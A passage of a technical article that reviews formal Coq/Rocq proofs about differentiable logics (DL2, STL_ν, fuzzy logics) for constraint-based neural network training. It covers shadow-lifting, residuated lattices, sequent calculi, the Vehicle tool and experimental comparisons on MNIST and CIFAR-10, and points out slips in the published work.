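The first term tends to 1/n. The fraction at the end of the second term is harder, because its numerator and denominator both tend to 0. By L'Hôpital's rule, the quotient of two functions that both tend to 0 has the same limit as the quotient of their derivatives, provided that the second quotient has a limit. The derivative of the numerator is e^t · h/(p + h), which tends to 0, and the derivative of the denominator, h, is 1. The fraction and the second term therefore tend to 0, and the whole quotient tends to 1/n. Affeldt and colleagues apply the rule to a larger fraction that includes the weights, with the same result.

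In a numerical check with p = −1, two conjuncts and ν = 1, the quotients approach 0.5 from both sides as h approaches 0. They are 0.452 for h = 0.1 and 0.495 for h = 0.01, and 0.544 for h = −0.1 and 0.505 for h = −0.01.

The substitution does not change the slope because a_min · e^(ã_i) differs from a_i only by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between a_i and the minimum. The negative formula therefore behaves like the plain weighted average in the positive one when the gaps are small.

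The printed derivation has a few slips. In the calculation for h above 0, for example, one line lacks a factor p and a ν, though the next line is correct. These slips don't affect the result, because Coq checked a separate formal proof. Affeldt and colleagues report that their first formal proof of the negative case was an order of magnitude longer than the proofs for DL2 and product logic.

### L'Hôpital's rule and the value at the endpoint

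MathComp-Analysis did not yet contain L'Hôpital's rule, and a Coq proof can't cite a textbook for a missing theorem. Affeldt and colleagues therefore had to prove the rule first, and before it Cauchy's mean value theorem, on which the usual proof rests. Cauchy's theorem concerns two functions f and g on an interval from a to b. If both are differentiable inside the interval and continuous up to its ends, and g′ is never zero inside, then at some point c between a and b

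f′(c) / g′(c) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (g(b) − g(a))

The library already had the ordinary mean value theorem and Rolle's theorem, which were enough to derive this.

The informal statement of L'Hôpital's rule in the 2024 paper omits the condition that f and g be continuous at the point a. It requires only that f(a) = g(a) = 0, and does not require the functions to be differentiable at a. For example, let a = 0, g(x) = x, and f(x) = x + 1 except that f(0) = 0. These functions meet all the printed conditions, and f′/g′ is 1 near 0, but f/g grows without bound as x approaches 0. The Coq version printed below the informal statement is correct because it also requires both functions to be differentiable at a, which makes them continuous there.

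For the 2026 paper, Affeldt and colleagues proved a more general version, following Walter Rudin's analysis textbook. It assumes that f(x) and g(x) tend to 0 as x approaches a from the right, and nothing about their values at a. To show that f/g tends to l whenever f′/g′ does, the proof takes any number q above l, picks an r between l and q, and proceeds as follows:

1. Close enough to a, say between a and c, f′/g′ stays below r.
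2. For any x and y with a < x < y < c, Cauchy's theorem makes (f(y) − f(x)) / (g(y) − g(x)) equal to f′/g′ at some point between them, so it is also below r.
3. As x tends to a, f(x) and g(x) tend to 0, which leaves f(y)/g(y) ≤ r < q.

The same argument with numbers below l gives the matching lower bound.

The third step divides by g(y), which must not be zero. The textbook argument for this relies on g(a) being 0. If g(y) were also 0, the derivative of g would be zero somewhere between a and y, which the theorem excludes. But the theorem's conditions don't require g(a) to be 0. With a = 0, for example, a function with g(x) = x to the right of 0 and g(0) = 5 meets them. Rudin tacitly gives both functions the value 0 at a. In Coq, the proof has to begin by defining new functions f₀ and g₀, which agree with f and g to the right of a and are 0 at a, and then work with those.

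Cauchy's theorem should depend only on the functions' values from a to b, but continuity at a normally involves values on both sides of a. Affeldt and colleagues therefore require only one-sided continuity at a and b.

In 2024 both theorems were in the project's own files. The guide by ndslusarz lists them in analysis_extra.v, among the lemmas that extend the MathComp-Analysis library. By 2026 Affeldt and colleagues had contributed L'Hôpital's rule to the library, in the file realfun.v. Their version covers limits from the right, from the left and from both sides, but not the cases with infinite limits, which shadow-lifting doesn't need.

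Affeldt and colleagues also criticise the 2020 sketch for not acknowledging that the proof needs L'Hôpital's rule. The positive case, the only one in the sketch, doesn't need it, as the calculation above shows. Even the difficult fraction in the negative case can do without it. Since t = −h/(p + h), a little algebra, which is in none of the papers, gives

((p + h) · e^t − p) / h = 1 − (e^t − 1) / t

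The right-hand side tends to 0 by the same standard limit as for h > 0. The rule is a useful addition to the library, but shadow-lifting could have been proved without it.

### What the checked statement covers

In prose, the 2024 and 2026 papers define shadow-lifting for every p other than 0. The Coq definition printed in both papers requires a positive derivative only for every p greater than 0. How much this leaves out depends on the logic:

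| Logic | Possible nonzero values | Covered by p > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | above 0, up to 1 | all |
| DL2 | below 0 | none |
| STL_ν | positive and negative | only the positive ones |

The formal statement for DL2 covers only numbers that no DL2 formula can have as its value. This mismatch is harmless because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1 everywhere, and the proof never uses the sign of p.

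The assumption p > 0 matters more for STL_ν, because negative values represent violated requirements, which training has to correct. The lemma for the negative formula, shadowlifting_stl_and_lt0, also assumes p > 0. But the interpretation function uses that formula only when the smallest conjunct is below 0. Near a point where all conjuncts have the same positive value, it uses the other formula. As printed, the lemma therefore gives the slope of the negative formula only where the logic never applies it, although the surrounding text presents the lemma as the missing half of the 2020 proof.

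Coq accepted the proof because the negative formula is a function of real numbers that is also defined for positive values, and the lemma about it is true.

The derivation above proves the missing statement, since it took p to be negative. The same algebra works for either sign of p. The smallest conjunct depends only on the sign of h. The calculation divides by p and by p + h, and neither is zero if h is small compared with p. All the exponents tend to 0, and the exponential function is continuous. Replacing p > 0 with p ≠ 0 in the lemma should therefore take only small changes to the proof, mainly where it uses the assumption to show that p + h isn't zero. The general definition would need the same replacement.

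### Away from equal values

In 2023, Ślusarz and colleagues described shadow-lifting as gradual improvement, meaning that if one conjunct increases, the whole conjunction should increase too. Their formal definition matches this description because it omits the equal-values condition.

STL_ν doesn't have it in this form, even when every conjunct is true. Fix the first of two conjuncts at 1 and let the second be 1 + u, with u at least 0. The formula for a positive minimum then simplifies to

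1 + u / (e^(νu) + 1)

For small u the fraction grows, but for large u the exponential outweighs it. The conjunction has these values:

| Second conjunct | ν = 1 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.189 | 1.091 |
| 2 | 1.269 | 1.047 |
| 3 | 1.238 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 1.072 | 1.000 |

At ν = 1, raising the second conjunct from 2 to 3 lowers the result from about 1.269 to 1.238. The result peaks when the second conjunct is about 2.28 times the first. For other values of ν, the ratio at the peak is about 1 + 1.28/ν. This is about 1.43 for ν = 3, the value Varnai and Dimarogonas used in their simulations.

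Beyond the peak, following the gradient lowers the stronger conjunct. When the conjuncts have values 1 and 3 and ν = 1, the slope is about 1.51 for the first and −0.09 for the second. Training would mostly raise the weaker conjunct, whose slope is about 17 times as large in magnitude, but it would also slightly reduce a margin the network already has.

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues restored the equal-values condition, but their plans for future work included the hypothesis that it can be dropped again. The hypothesis holds for DL2, because its slopes are 1 everywhere. It also holds for product logic as long as no conjunct is 0, because each slope is the product of the other values. It is false for STL_ν, as the table shows.

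For STL_ν, the theorem guarantees positive slopes only where all conjuncts are equal and, because the slopes change continuously there, in some neighbourhood of those points. The slope at equal values is 1/n for every ν, but the neighbourhood shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ν. It disappears in the limiting logic STL_∞, where the conjunction is the minimum and has no derivative at equal values.

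## Residuated lattices and sequent calculi for the same logics, 2026

No single conjunction can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting, but the 2026 syntax has two conjunctions, ∧ and ⊙, which together can cover all three properties. The pairing comes from the algebra of fuzzy logics, which is based on structures called residuated lattices. In their extended paper of February 2026, Affeldt and colleagues investigated whether DL2 and STL_ν, which come from machine learning, fit the same algebra.

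### The residuation law

A lattice is a set of values with two operations, ∧ and ∨, that behave like minimum and maximum. Both are commutative and associative, and they satisfy the absorption laws

x ∧ (x ∨ y) = x  and  x ∨ (x ∧ y) = x

These laws imply that ∧ is idempotent. By the law on the right, x equals x ∨ (x ∧ x), so x ∧ x equals x ∧ (x ∨ (x ∧ x)), which is x by the law on the left. A lattice conjunction is therefore both associative and idempotent, so it cannot be shadow-lifting.

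A residuated lattice also has a conjunction ⊙ that need not be idempotent. It is commutative and associative, and has a unit, a value that leaves every x unchanged when combined with it. An implication ⇒ completes the structure, and the residuation law ties it to ⊙:

x ⊙ y ≤ z exactly when y ≤ x ⇒ z

So x ⇒ z is the largest y that one can combine with x without rising above z. In DL2, ⊙ is addition, the unit is 0, and

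x ⇒ z = −max(x − z, 0)

The implication from −2 to −5 is −3, because adding −3 to −2 gives exactly −5. Both sides of the law hold for y = −4, since −6 ≤ −5 and −4 ≤ −3, and both fail for y = −1. The implication from −5 to −2 is 0, because any DL2 value can be added to −5 without exceeding −2.

The proof has two cases. If x is greater than z, both sides of the law reduce to y ≤ z − x. If x is at most z, the implication is 0, and both sides hold for every y that is not positive. The printed proof covers x = z and x > z but omits x < z, the only case that depends on DL2's domain. The law can fail in that case if y is positive. With x = −5, z = −2 and y = 1, −4 ≤ −2 holds but 1 ≤ 0 does not. In Rocq, DL2's truth values are arbitrary real numbers, so the formal proof must use the fact that no DL2 formula has a positive value.

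This implication suits training better than the older "not P or S". For the same network f(x) = 3x, with x̂ = 0, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the premise P has the value 0 inside the region, so P ⇒ S has the same value as S. At x = 0.09 that is −0.07, where the older translation gave about −0.00013. Outside the region, however, the new implication departs from ordinary logic, in which an implication with a false premise is true. At x = 0.2, P has the value −0.1 and S has −0.4, so P ⇒ S has −0.3 rather than 0. The implication reaches 0 everywhere only if the output never exceeds δ by more than the input exceeds ε, which is a stronger requirement than robustness.

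### The connectives of 2026

In every logic below, ∧ is the minimum and ∨ the maximum. When a is at most b, a ⇒ b has the top value, which is 1 in the fuzzy logics, 0 in DL2 and ∞ in STL_∞. The other connectives are:

| Logic | a ⊙ b | a ⊕ b | a ⇒ b, if a > b | not a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | b | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a + b | 1 − a |
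| Yager | as before | as before | 1 − ((1 − b)^p − (1 − a)^p)^(1/p) | 1 − (1 − (1 − a)^p)^(1/p) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | b / a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |
| DL2 | a + b | −(a · b) | b − a | none |
| STL_∞ | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | b | −a |

STL_ν is not in the table because it keeps its one conjunction, with the matching disjunction and negation, and has no implication.

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues used 1 − a for "not a" in all four fuzzy logics. The new negations follow from each logic's implication, because "not a" now means "a implies false". For Łukasiewicz logic this still gives 1 − a. In product logic it gives 0/a, which is 0 for every positive a, and Gödel logic has the same result. In both logics, 0.001 and 0.999 therefore have the same negation, 0. Negating twice no longer restores the original value, since 0.5 becomes 0 and then 1.

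A two-valued negation gives training no gradient, and it conflicts with the graded comparisons. The false formula 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75 in the fuzzy logics, so in Gödel and product logic "not (5 ≤ 3)" has the value 0, although it is true. "Not not (5 ≤ 3)" then has the value 1, although it is false. The Boolean soundness of these two logics, proved in 2024, therefore no longer holds with this negation.

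DL2 has the same problem with its new implication. The values of 5 ≤ 3, 6 ≤ 3 and 4 ≤ 3 are −2, −3 and −1. "5 ≤ 3 implies 6 ≤ 3" is true because its premise is false, but its value is −1. A second implication, with that whole formula as its premise and 4 ≤ 3 as its conclusion, is false but has the value 0, which means true. These counterexamples are not in the paper. Affeldt and colleagues call Boolean soundness "adequacy" and leave the effect of comparisons on it to future work, though they still describe DL2 as adequate in their summary.

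### Which logics satisfy the axioms

The paper compares the logics on seven properties. A logic is "involutive" if negating twice restores the value and negation exchanges ∧ and ∨. It is "dual" if ⊕ is associative and negation exchanges ⊕ and ⊙.

| Logic | Residuated lattice | "Not a" is "a implies false" | Involutive negation | ⊕ dual to ⊙ | Idempotent ⊙ | Shadow-lifting | Sound calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
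| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yager | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | unknown |
| Product | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| STL_ν | no | no | yes | – | – | yes | none |
| STL_∞ | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, without negation |

The entries for Yager logic cannot all be right for the connectives as printed. With p = 2 and a = b = 0.5, "not (a ⊙ b)" is about 0.29, while "(not a) ⊕ (not b)" is about 0.19, so ⊕ is not dual to ⊙. The older negation, 1 − a, would restore duality, but it equals "a implies false" only when p = 1. Rocq could not have accepted proofs of both duality and the negation law for the printed connectives, so the code must either use different definitions or lack one of the proofs.

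Affeldt and colleagues regard a residuated lattice, shadow-lifting and a sound calculus as the minimum for a logic meant to satisfy algebraists, machine-learning researchers and proof theorists. Only product logic and DL2 have all three.

DL2 is closer to product logic than the table suggests. For ∧, ∨, ⊙ and ⇒, it is product logic without the value 0. The exponential function maps DL2's values to the numbers above 0 and up to 1, turns sums into products and preserves order, so it turns DL2's implication into that of product logic. For example, the implication from −2 to −5 is −3 in DL2. In product logic, −2 and −5 become about 0.135 and 0.0067, and the implication is their quotient, about 0.05, which is e^(−3).

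That missing value corresponds to −∞, which could serve as DL2's "false". Adding it would allow negation to be defined as "a implies false", but this negation would again be two-valued, since it would equal −∞ for every finite a. *Propositional Logics for the Lawvere Quantale* (2023) defines "not φ" as "φ implies false" in logics whose domain resembles that of the original DL2.

### STL_ν tends to the minimum

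Affeldt and colleagues prove that the STL_ν conjunction approaches the minimum as ν grows, which justifies defining STL_∞ with the minimum. Suppose all the values are positive and k of them equal the smallest, a_min. Those k have ã_i = 0, so each has weight 1 for every ν. Every other value has a positive ã_i, so its weight e^(−ν·ã_i) tends to 0. The weighted sum therefore tends to k · a_min and the sum of the weights to k, so their ratio, which is the conjunction, tends to a_min.

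When the minimum is negative, the weights behave in the same way, and the additional factor e^(ã_i) does not depend on ν. When the minimum is 0, the conjunction is 0 for every ν. Some values are:

| ν | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.1 | −1 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.269 | 1.048 | −0.851 |
| 3 | 1.047 | 1.043 | −0.928 |
| 10 | 1.00005 | 1.027 | −0.997 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000005 | −1.000 |

Values close together need a larger ν because their weights separate more slowly. The paper does not prove the matching limit for "or", but it follows by reversing the signs of the inputs and the result.

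This short argument took more work in Rocq. Each partial limit needs its own proof, under conditions such as the list being non-empty and its values positive, and the library lacked several lemmas on minima over lists.

At the limit, conjunction becomes associative and STL_∞ is a residuated lattice, but shadow-lifting is lost. Affeldt and colleagues suggest that ν could act as a switch between the continuous and the discrete, and write that STL_ν and STL_∞ together cover all the properties in their table, but neither has a negation that equals "a implies false". Laws that hold at the limit can also fail at every finite ν, so a proof about STL_∞ does not establish the same result for the loss that training uses. For example, "A and B" is never greater than A in STL_∞, but when A = 1 and B = 1.1 it is always greater than A in STL_ν, because it is an average of the two values with positive weights.

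### Sequents as inequalities

In the 2023 work with LJ, a sequent Q ⊢ P meant that P follows from the assumptions Q. In the 2026 calculi, both sides are lists of formulas, and a sequent stands for an inequality between real numbers. In DL2, the sum of the values on the left must be at most the sum of the values on the right, and an empty side counts as 0. For example, A, A ⇒ B ⊢ B is the rule that B follows from A and "A implies B". If A is −2 and B is −5, then A ⇒ B is −3, so both sides equal −5.

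Product logic uses products on both sides, while Gödel logic and STL_∞ use the minimum on the left and the maximum on the right. A calculus is sound if its rules derive only statements that hold under this reading. So a DL2 proof of ⊢ A guarantees that A has the value 0.

The algebra determines which rules are available. Weakening adds an assumption on the left, which is sound in DL2 because adding a nonpositive number can't raise a sum. Contraction replaces two copies of an assumption with one, which requires an idempotent conjunction. If R is −1 and P is −2, then R, R ⊢ P holds in DL2 but R ⊢ P does not. The calculi for Gödel logic and STL_∞ therefore include contraction, while those for DL2, product and Łukasiewicz logic omit it.

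A single sequent cannot express the fact that, of any two real numbers, one is at most the other. Neither A ⊢ B nor B ⊢ A is provable for arbitrary A and B, because which one holds depends on their values. A hypersequent lists several sequents separated by bars and holds if at least one of them does, so A ⊢ B | B ⊢ A always holds. With A = −2 and B = −5, it holds because B ⊢ A does.

### The communication rule

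The rule that derives this hypersequent is called communication:

```
 G | Q₁, R₁ ⊢ P      G | Q₂, R₂ ⊢ S
-------------------------------------
   G | Q₁, Q₂ ⊢ P | R₁, R₂ ⊢ S
```

Here G stands for any further sequents, which the rule leaves alone. The rule exchanges R₁ and Q₂ between the two sequents. To derive A ⊢ B | B ⊢ A, start from B ⊢ B and A ⊢ A, which need no proof. Let R₁ be B and Q₂ be A, with Q₁ and R₂ empty. The exchange moves A in front of B and B in front of A. The rules for implication and "or" then give

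⊢ (A ⇒ B) ∨ (B ⇒ A)

a law called prelinearity, which expresses in one formula that the values are totally ordered.

To show that communication is sound for DL2, let q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, p and s be the sums of the values in the corresponding lists. If either premise holds because of a sequent in G, the conclusion holds because of the same sequent. Otherwise q₁ + r₁ ≤ p and q₂ + r₂ ≤ s. There are two cases:

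- If q₂ ≤ r₁, then q₁ + q₂ ≤ q₁ + r₁ ≤ p, so Q₁, Q₂ ⊢ P holds.
- If q₂ > r₁, then r₁ + r₂ < q₂ + r₂ ≤ s, so R₁, R₂ ⊢ S holds.

The proof of soundness is an induction with one such case for each rule. Affeldt and colleagues checked it in Rocq for DL2, STL_∞, and the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product calculi. They took the last three from the literature on fuzzy logic, and report no earlier formalisation of the fuzzy results.

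The published calculi cover only a few connectives, so Affeldt and colleagues added rules for the others and derived them from the original rules, whose completeness had already been proved on paper. The exception is ⊕ in product logic, which the other connectives can't define. One derivation for Łukasiewicz logic needed an extended implication rule that, they note, paper proofs often use without stating. They wrote hypersequents as nested lists, which required explicit reordering rules. The proofs were still shorter than they would have been with unordered collections, because the library supports lists better.

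The printed interpretation of Łukasiewicz sequents does not support this kind of induction because it applies ⊙, with its cut-off at 0, to both sides. One rule of the calculus splits Q₁, Q₂ ⊢ P₁, P₂ into Q₁ ⊢ P₁ | Q₂ ⊢ P₂. If the values on the left are 0.5 and 0.4 and those on the right are 0.1 and 0.1, both sides of the premise are cut off at 0, so the premise holds. But the conclusion fails, since 0.5 ≤ 0.1 and 0.4 ≤ 0.1 are both false. Comparing the sums before the cut-off makes the induction work. The printed statement then follows, because cutting off both sides at 0 preserves the inequality.

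The paper gives no calculus for Yager logic, and Affeldt and colleagues suggest this is because prelinearity fails. They calculate its value as 0.86 when p = 2 and both values are 0.5, but it should be 1. Their calculation uses "not a or b" instead of the implication in their own table, and the expression they print equals 0.71. With the implication from the table, prelinearity always has the value 1.

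The Łukasiewicz rules for "false" and implication are also sound for Yager logic. The function that sends a to 1 − (1 − a)^p preserves order and turns Yager's ⊙ into the Łukasiewicz ⊙, so by the residuation law the implications also correspond. The paper mentions that the two logics are isomorphic, so the "unknown" in its table could be "yes".

### The calculi for DL2 and STL_∞

The DL2 calculus has rules for ⊙, ∧, ∨, implication and "true". It has none for "false" or negation, which DL2 does not define, and none for ⊕, because without negation nothing links multiplication to addition. It also has no way to refute a formula. In LJ, A ⊢ with an empty right side means that A leads to a contradiction. In DL2 it means only that the value of A is at most 0, which is true of every formula.

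The calculi for STL_∞ and Gödel logic share most of their rules. Without negation, the two logics differ only in the names of their truth values, because any strictly increasing function from [0, 1] onto [−∞, ∞] preserves minimum, maximum and implication.

The usual negation rules fail in STL_∞. They derive A, not A ⊢ B from A ⊢ A, so a contradiction implies anything. But this sequent fails when A is 2 and B is −3, because the left side is then min(2, −2) = −2, which is greater than −3. This problem can't arise in Gödel logic, because either A or "not A" always has the value 0. Affeldt and colleagues considered giving STL_∞ a negation like Gödel logic's, but left this and special rules for the existing negation to future work.

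The 2026 work proposes no sequent calculus for STL_ν. An ordinary sequent joins the formulas on each side with commas and ignores how they are grouped, but grouping changes the value of an STL_ν conjunction. The work suggests looking at calculi designed for non-associative logics, such as the non-associative Lambek calculus from linguistics.

### Weak completeness

A calculus is complete if it can derive everything that holds. For DL2 and STL_∞, Affeldt and colleagues proved only weak completeness, which requires the calculus to derive the relevant laws of a distributive residuated lattice other than residuation. For example, it must derive both A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A and B ∧ A ⊢ A ∧ B. They left out residuation because it relates two inequalities instead of comparing two formulas.

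A calculus that fails this test is incomplete, but one that passes may be incomplete too. Residuation is the only axiom on their list that involves implication, so a calculus with no rules for implication could be weakly complete. The calculi also treat comparisons as unanalysed atoms, so they can't derive ⊢ 3 ≤ 5, although it holds in DL2. The 2023 LJ version had an arithmetic rule for this purpose.

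If atoms may take any value, completeness for STL_∞ without negation should follow from the known result for Gödel logic, because the two logics correspond closely. Completeness with negation is still an open question.

### Capucci's logic

Affeldt and colleagues expect Capucci's logic to combine algebra, analysis and proof theory most elegantly. Its truth values run from 0 to infinity, and "not a" is 1/a. In February 2026 they described it as still under development. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, which followed in May, gives proof rules and an algebra for its propositional part.

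The logic keeps multiplication as its ⊙, as in product logic. Implication is b/a for ordinary positive values, with no cut-off at 1, so it has a slope everywhere. In place of minimum and maximum, it has soft versions with an adjustable hardness p:

a ∧ b = (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p)

a ∨ b = (a^p + b^p)^(1/p)

For a = 2 and b = 3 they give:

| p | a ∧ b | a ∨ b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 3.61 |
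| 10 | 1.997 | 3.005 |
| ∞ | 2 | 3 |

For finite p, both operations are associative, and for ordinary positive values both rise whenever either argument rises. The trade-off is that conjunction is not idempotent, since "A and A" has the value of A multiplied by 2^(−1/p), a factor of 0.5 for p = 1 and about 0.93 for p = 10.

Proofs in this logic have numerical values too. The axiom A ⊢ A has value 1, and each rule specifies how to combine the values of its premises. To prove something from "A or B", one needs a proof from A and a proof from B, and the rule combines their values with the soft "and". A proof of A ∨ A ⊢ A therefore has value 0.5 for p = 1. The provability of a sequent is the highest value among its proofs.

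The main theorem about these rules is cut-elimination. The cut rule joins two proofs through an intermediate formula, as a mathematician does when using a lemma. The theorem shows that removing this rule does not lower any sequent's provability. As a result, a finite search can determine how provable a sequent is. Affeldt and colleagues left comparable results for their own calculi to future work.

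The matching algebra, called a softale, generalises residuated lattices by grading the order. In a lattice, x ≤ y either holds or doesn't, while a softale assigns the pair (x, y) a number from 0 to infinity. Residuated lattices with a suitable negation are the special case in which that number is always 0 or infinity.

The paper also connects provability to training through an adequacy theorem. The atoms are the network's outputs and the labels, and e^(−loss) equals the provability of the specification from their given values. This gives every loss value a logical meaning, including those between complete success and complete failure. In DL2, Fischer and colleagues had characterised only the value 0.

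This property differs from Boolean soundness, which the soft connectives don't have. The paper's example code gives "x ≤ y" the loss x − y, so the false comparison 3.1 ≤ 3 has a loss of 0.1 and a truth value of about 0.905. With p = 1, the false formula "3.1 ≤ 3 or 3.1 ≤ 3" has the value 1.81, so it counts as true if the threshold for truth is 1. With p = 10, its value is 0.97, which is below the threshold. The paper also considers counting every value above 0 as true, but then any network with a finite loss meets its specification.

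According to the same paper, Janis Bailitis and colleagues formalised the calculus in Rocq in 2026. They followed Olivier Laurent's formalisation of linear logic and added a recursive function that computes the value of each proof. Their proof of cut-elimination has the same structure as Laurent's, with an extra argument that the value never falls. The calculus has no quantifiers over infinite domains. Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues are formalising those quantifiers in a separate project.

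## From the formal definitions to trained networks

The theorems are about functions of real numbers, but training runs a program. Vehicle, the tool in which Ślusarz and colleagues implemented LDL, generates part of that program from a specification. Affeldt and colleagues note that Vehicle's specification language is embedded in Haskell.

### A specification in Vehicle

A small specification might look like this:

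```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
atMostTwo : Bool
atMostTwo = forall x . 0 <= x ! 0 <= 1 => f x ! 0 <= 2
```

It requires the output of f to be at most 2 for every input between 0 and 1. Vehicle's *Training with a specification* explains how to train with such a file. Vehicle compiles each property into a Python function that takes the network and returns the constraint loss. The function can be compiled for PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two training libraries Vehicle supports. To evaluate "forall", it calls a sampler, which searches for an input that breaks the requirement. According to Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, the default samplers build on the fast gradient sign method, which moves each entry of the input by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Users can supply their own samplers.

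Each training step then lowers a weighted sum of the constraint loss and the ordinary loss, with equal weights in the documentation's example.

After training, the user can run a verifier on the same specification. The tutorial reports that, for one network that classifies pictures of clothing, Vehicle verified robustness for 82.6% of 500 images at the smallest ε tested. As ε grew, the share fell to 29.8%, then 3.8%, then zero. Vehicle can also export a verified property to the proof assistant Agda, for use as a lemma in a larger proof. *Vehicle* demonstrates this with what it calls a toy scenario, a car controller that contains a neural network.

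### The logics on offer

In mid-2026 Vehicle offered two built-in logics, DL2 and one called "Vehicle". The "Vehicle" logic is the default according to the text, but a comment in the sample code gives DL2 as the default. An earlier version of the interface also listed Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logic, but neither list includes STL_ν. DL2 is therefore the only one of the seven logics in the Rocq formalisation that users can now select by name.

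Vehicle's users can define other differentiable logics by filling in 13 entries: values for true and false, six comparisons, and operations for the connectives. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* gives a sample definition in which 0 is true and larger numbers are worse, as in the original DL2. But its entry for "x = y" is −|x − y|, which has the wrong sign. This gives "1 = 3" the value −2, while "5 ≤ 3" has the value 2. Since "and" is addition, the conjunction of these two false formulas has the value 0, which means true. A type checker would accept the definition because every entry has the required type, but a soundness proof would fail at the first case.

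The tutorial contains a similar mistake. It translates the requirement f(0) > 2 into the loss f(0) − 2, but minimising that loss lowers f(0), when the requirement needs it to be higher. The loss should be 2 − f(0).

### The 2023 experiment

Ślusarz and colleagues used their extension of Vehicle to run a preliminary test of the logics on robustness. They trained a simple two-layer network on MNIST with the loss α · L_CE + β · L_DL, where L_CE is cross-entropy and L_DL is the loss from the logic. They varied α and β and measured accuracy and how often the constraint held. They present the results only as a graph and describe them as broadly consistent with earlier trends.

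The experiment did not implement the quantifiers as defined. Their semantics uses the worst input, but the program sampled inputs at random because good heuristics for finding the worst one were beyond the paper's scope. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it misses most of the violations that a search finds, and DL2's penalty gives no gradient at inputs where the requirement holds. The graph is therefore weak evidence about how the logics would compare in the intended setting.

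### A larger comparison

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, compared DL2 with several fuzzy logics on four image collections, but did not include STL_ν. Their 2023 version applied the constraints only to training images, and too few of those images violated the constraints to have much effect. In the 2024 version, they searched for violations near each image. They also used GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the weights of the two losses during training, so that a badly chosen weight would not put one logic at a disadvantage.

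They first trained for standard robustness, with δ = 0.1 and an ε of 0.4 for MNIST and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST, the pictures of clothing. "Random" and "attacked" give the share of randomly changed images, and of images found by the search, that met the requirement:

| Data and loss | Accuracy | Random | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no logic | 99.17% | 79.41% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, DL2 | 92.97% | 99.44% | 80.82% |
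| MNIST, fuzzy | 91.02% | 100.00% | 93.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, no logic | 89.79% | 55.81% | 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DL2 | 79.22% | 99.66% | 58.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fuzzy | 75.23% | 99.55% | 86.89% |

The conclusion of the robustness formula is a single comparison, so this test doesn't involve "and" at all. It compares DL2's absolute difference with a relative one,

1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|)

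Except when both numbers are 0, this formula gives the same values as the repaired comparison with |r + s|, once the values of that comparison are cut off at 0. So it avoids the errors with negative numbers in the versions published in 2023 and 2024.

The ranking varies even for one property and one dataset. In the 2025 MNIST experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, the fuzzy loss scored 92.18% on attacked images, almost the same as DL2, but its accuracy was 86.27%, over ten points below DL2's.

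Three further constraints in the 2024 comparison test the connectives:

- **Traffic signs.** For each of six groups, such as speed limits, the total probability must be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.
- **Even and odd digits.** If the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the correct one must together have at least three times the probability of the odd digits. A second implication exchanges even and odd.
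- **Similar classes.** In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, if "cat" has a probability of at least 0.1, then "dog" must have at least the probability of "frog". Each of the other classes has a similar rule.

The table gives the share of attacked images that met each constraint and, for the last one, the accuracy as well. Gödel and product logic appear with two implications each, the older "not a or b" and the one that satisfies the residuation law:

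| Logic | Signs | Even/odd | Similar classes | Accuracy, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 63.61% | 25.18% | 36.96% | 62.83% |
| DL2 | 88.61% | 72.39% | 61.69% | 65.54% |
| Gödel, "not a or b" | 93.58% | 77.59% | 21.79% | 13.93% |
| Gödel, residuated | 93.58% | 89.47% | 86.08% | 58.94% |
| Product, "not a or b" | 92.77% | 99.94% | 13.25% | 13.06% |
| Product, residuated | 92.77% | 48.27% | 79.65% | 52.50% |
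| Łukasiewicz | 94.21% | 99.93% | 97.07% | 18.66% |
| Yager | 93.08% | 99.57% | 24.60% | 16.59% |

The traffic sign constraint has no implication, so the two versions of a logic share a result there.

### Whether the proved properties predict training

Shadow-lifting did not predict the best conjunction. Of the networks trained with a logic on traffic signs, those using the two shadow-lifting logics, DL2 and product, scored lowest. The network using Łukasiewicz logic, which lacks both shadow-lifting and Boolean soundness, scored highest. DL2 also uses a different comparison, so the fairer contrast is among the four fuzzy logics, whose scores are within 1.5 points of each other. Flinkow and colleagues do not consider the differences significant. They used test-set results to choose which late epoch to report, and their tables do not show the spread over repeated runs.

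Whether an implication satisfies the residuation law predicts accuracy no better. On similar classes, Gödel and product logic keep much of their accuracy with the residuated implication and fall almost to chance with the older one. But accuracy also collapses with the Łukasiewicz implication, which is residuated too. On even and odd digits, the network trained with the residuated product implication does worst of all.

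The CIFAR-10 failure is the problem that van Krieken and colleagues had described for implications. A network can satisfy "if cat, then dog rather than frog" by giving "cat" a low probability, even in a picture of a cat. A similar problem explains the scores above 99% for even and odd digits. Each of those networks gave the digits of one parity a total probability below 0.6 on every image, so one of the two implications always held because its premise was false.

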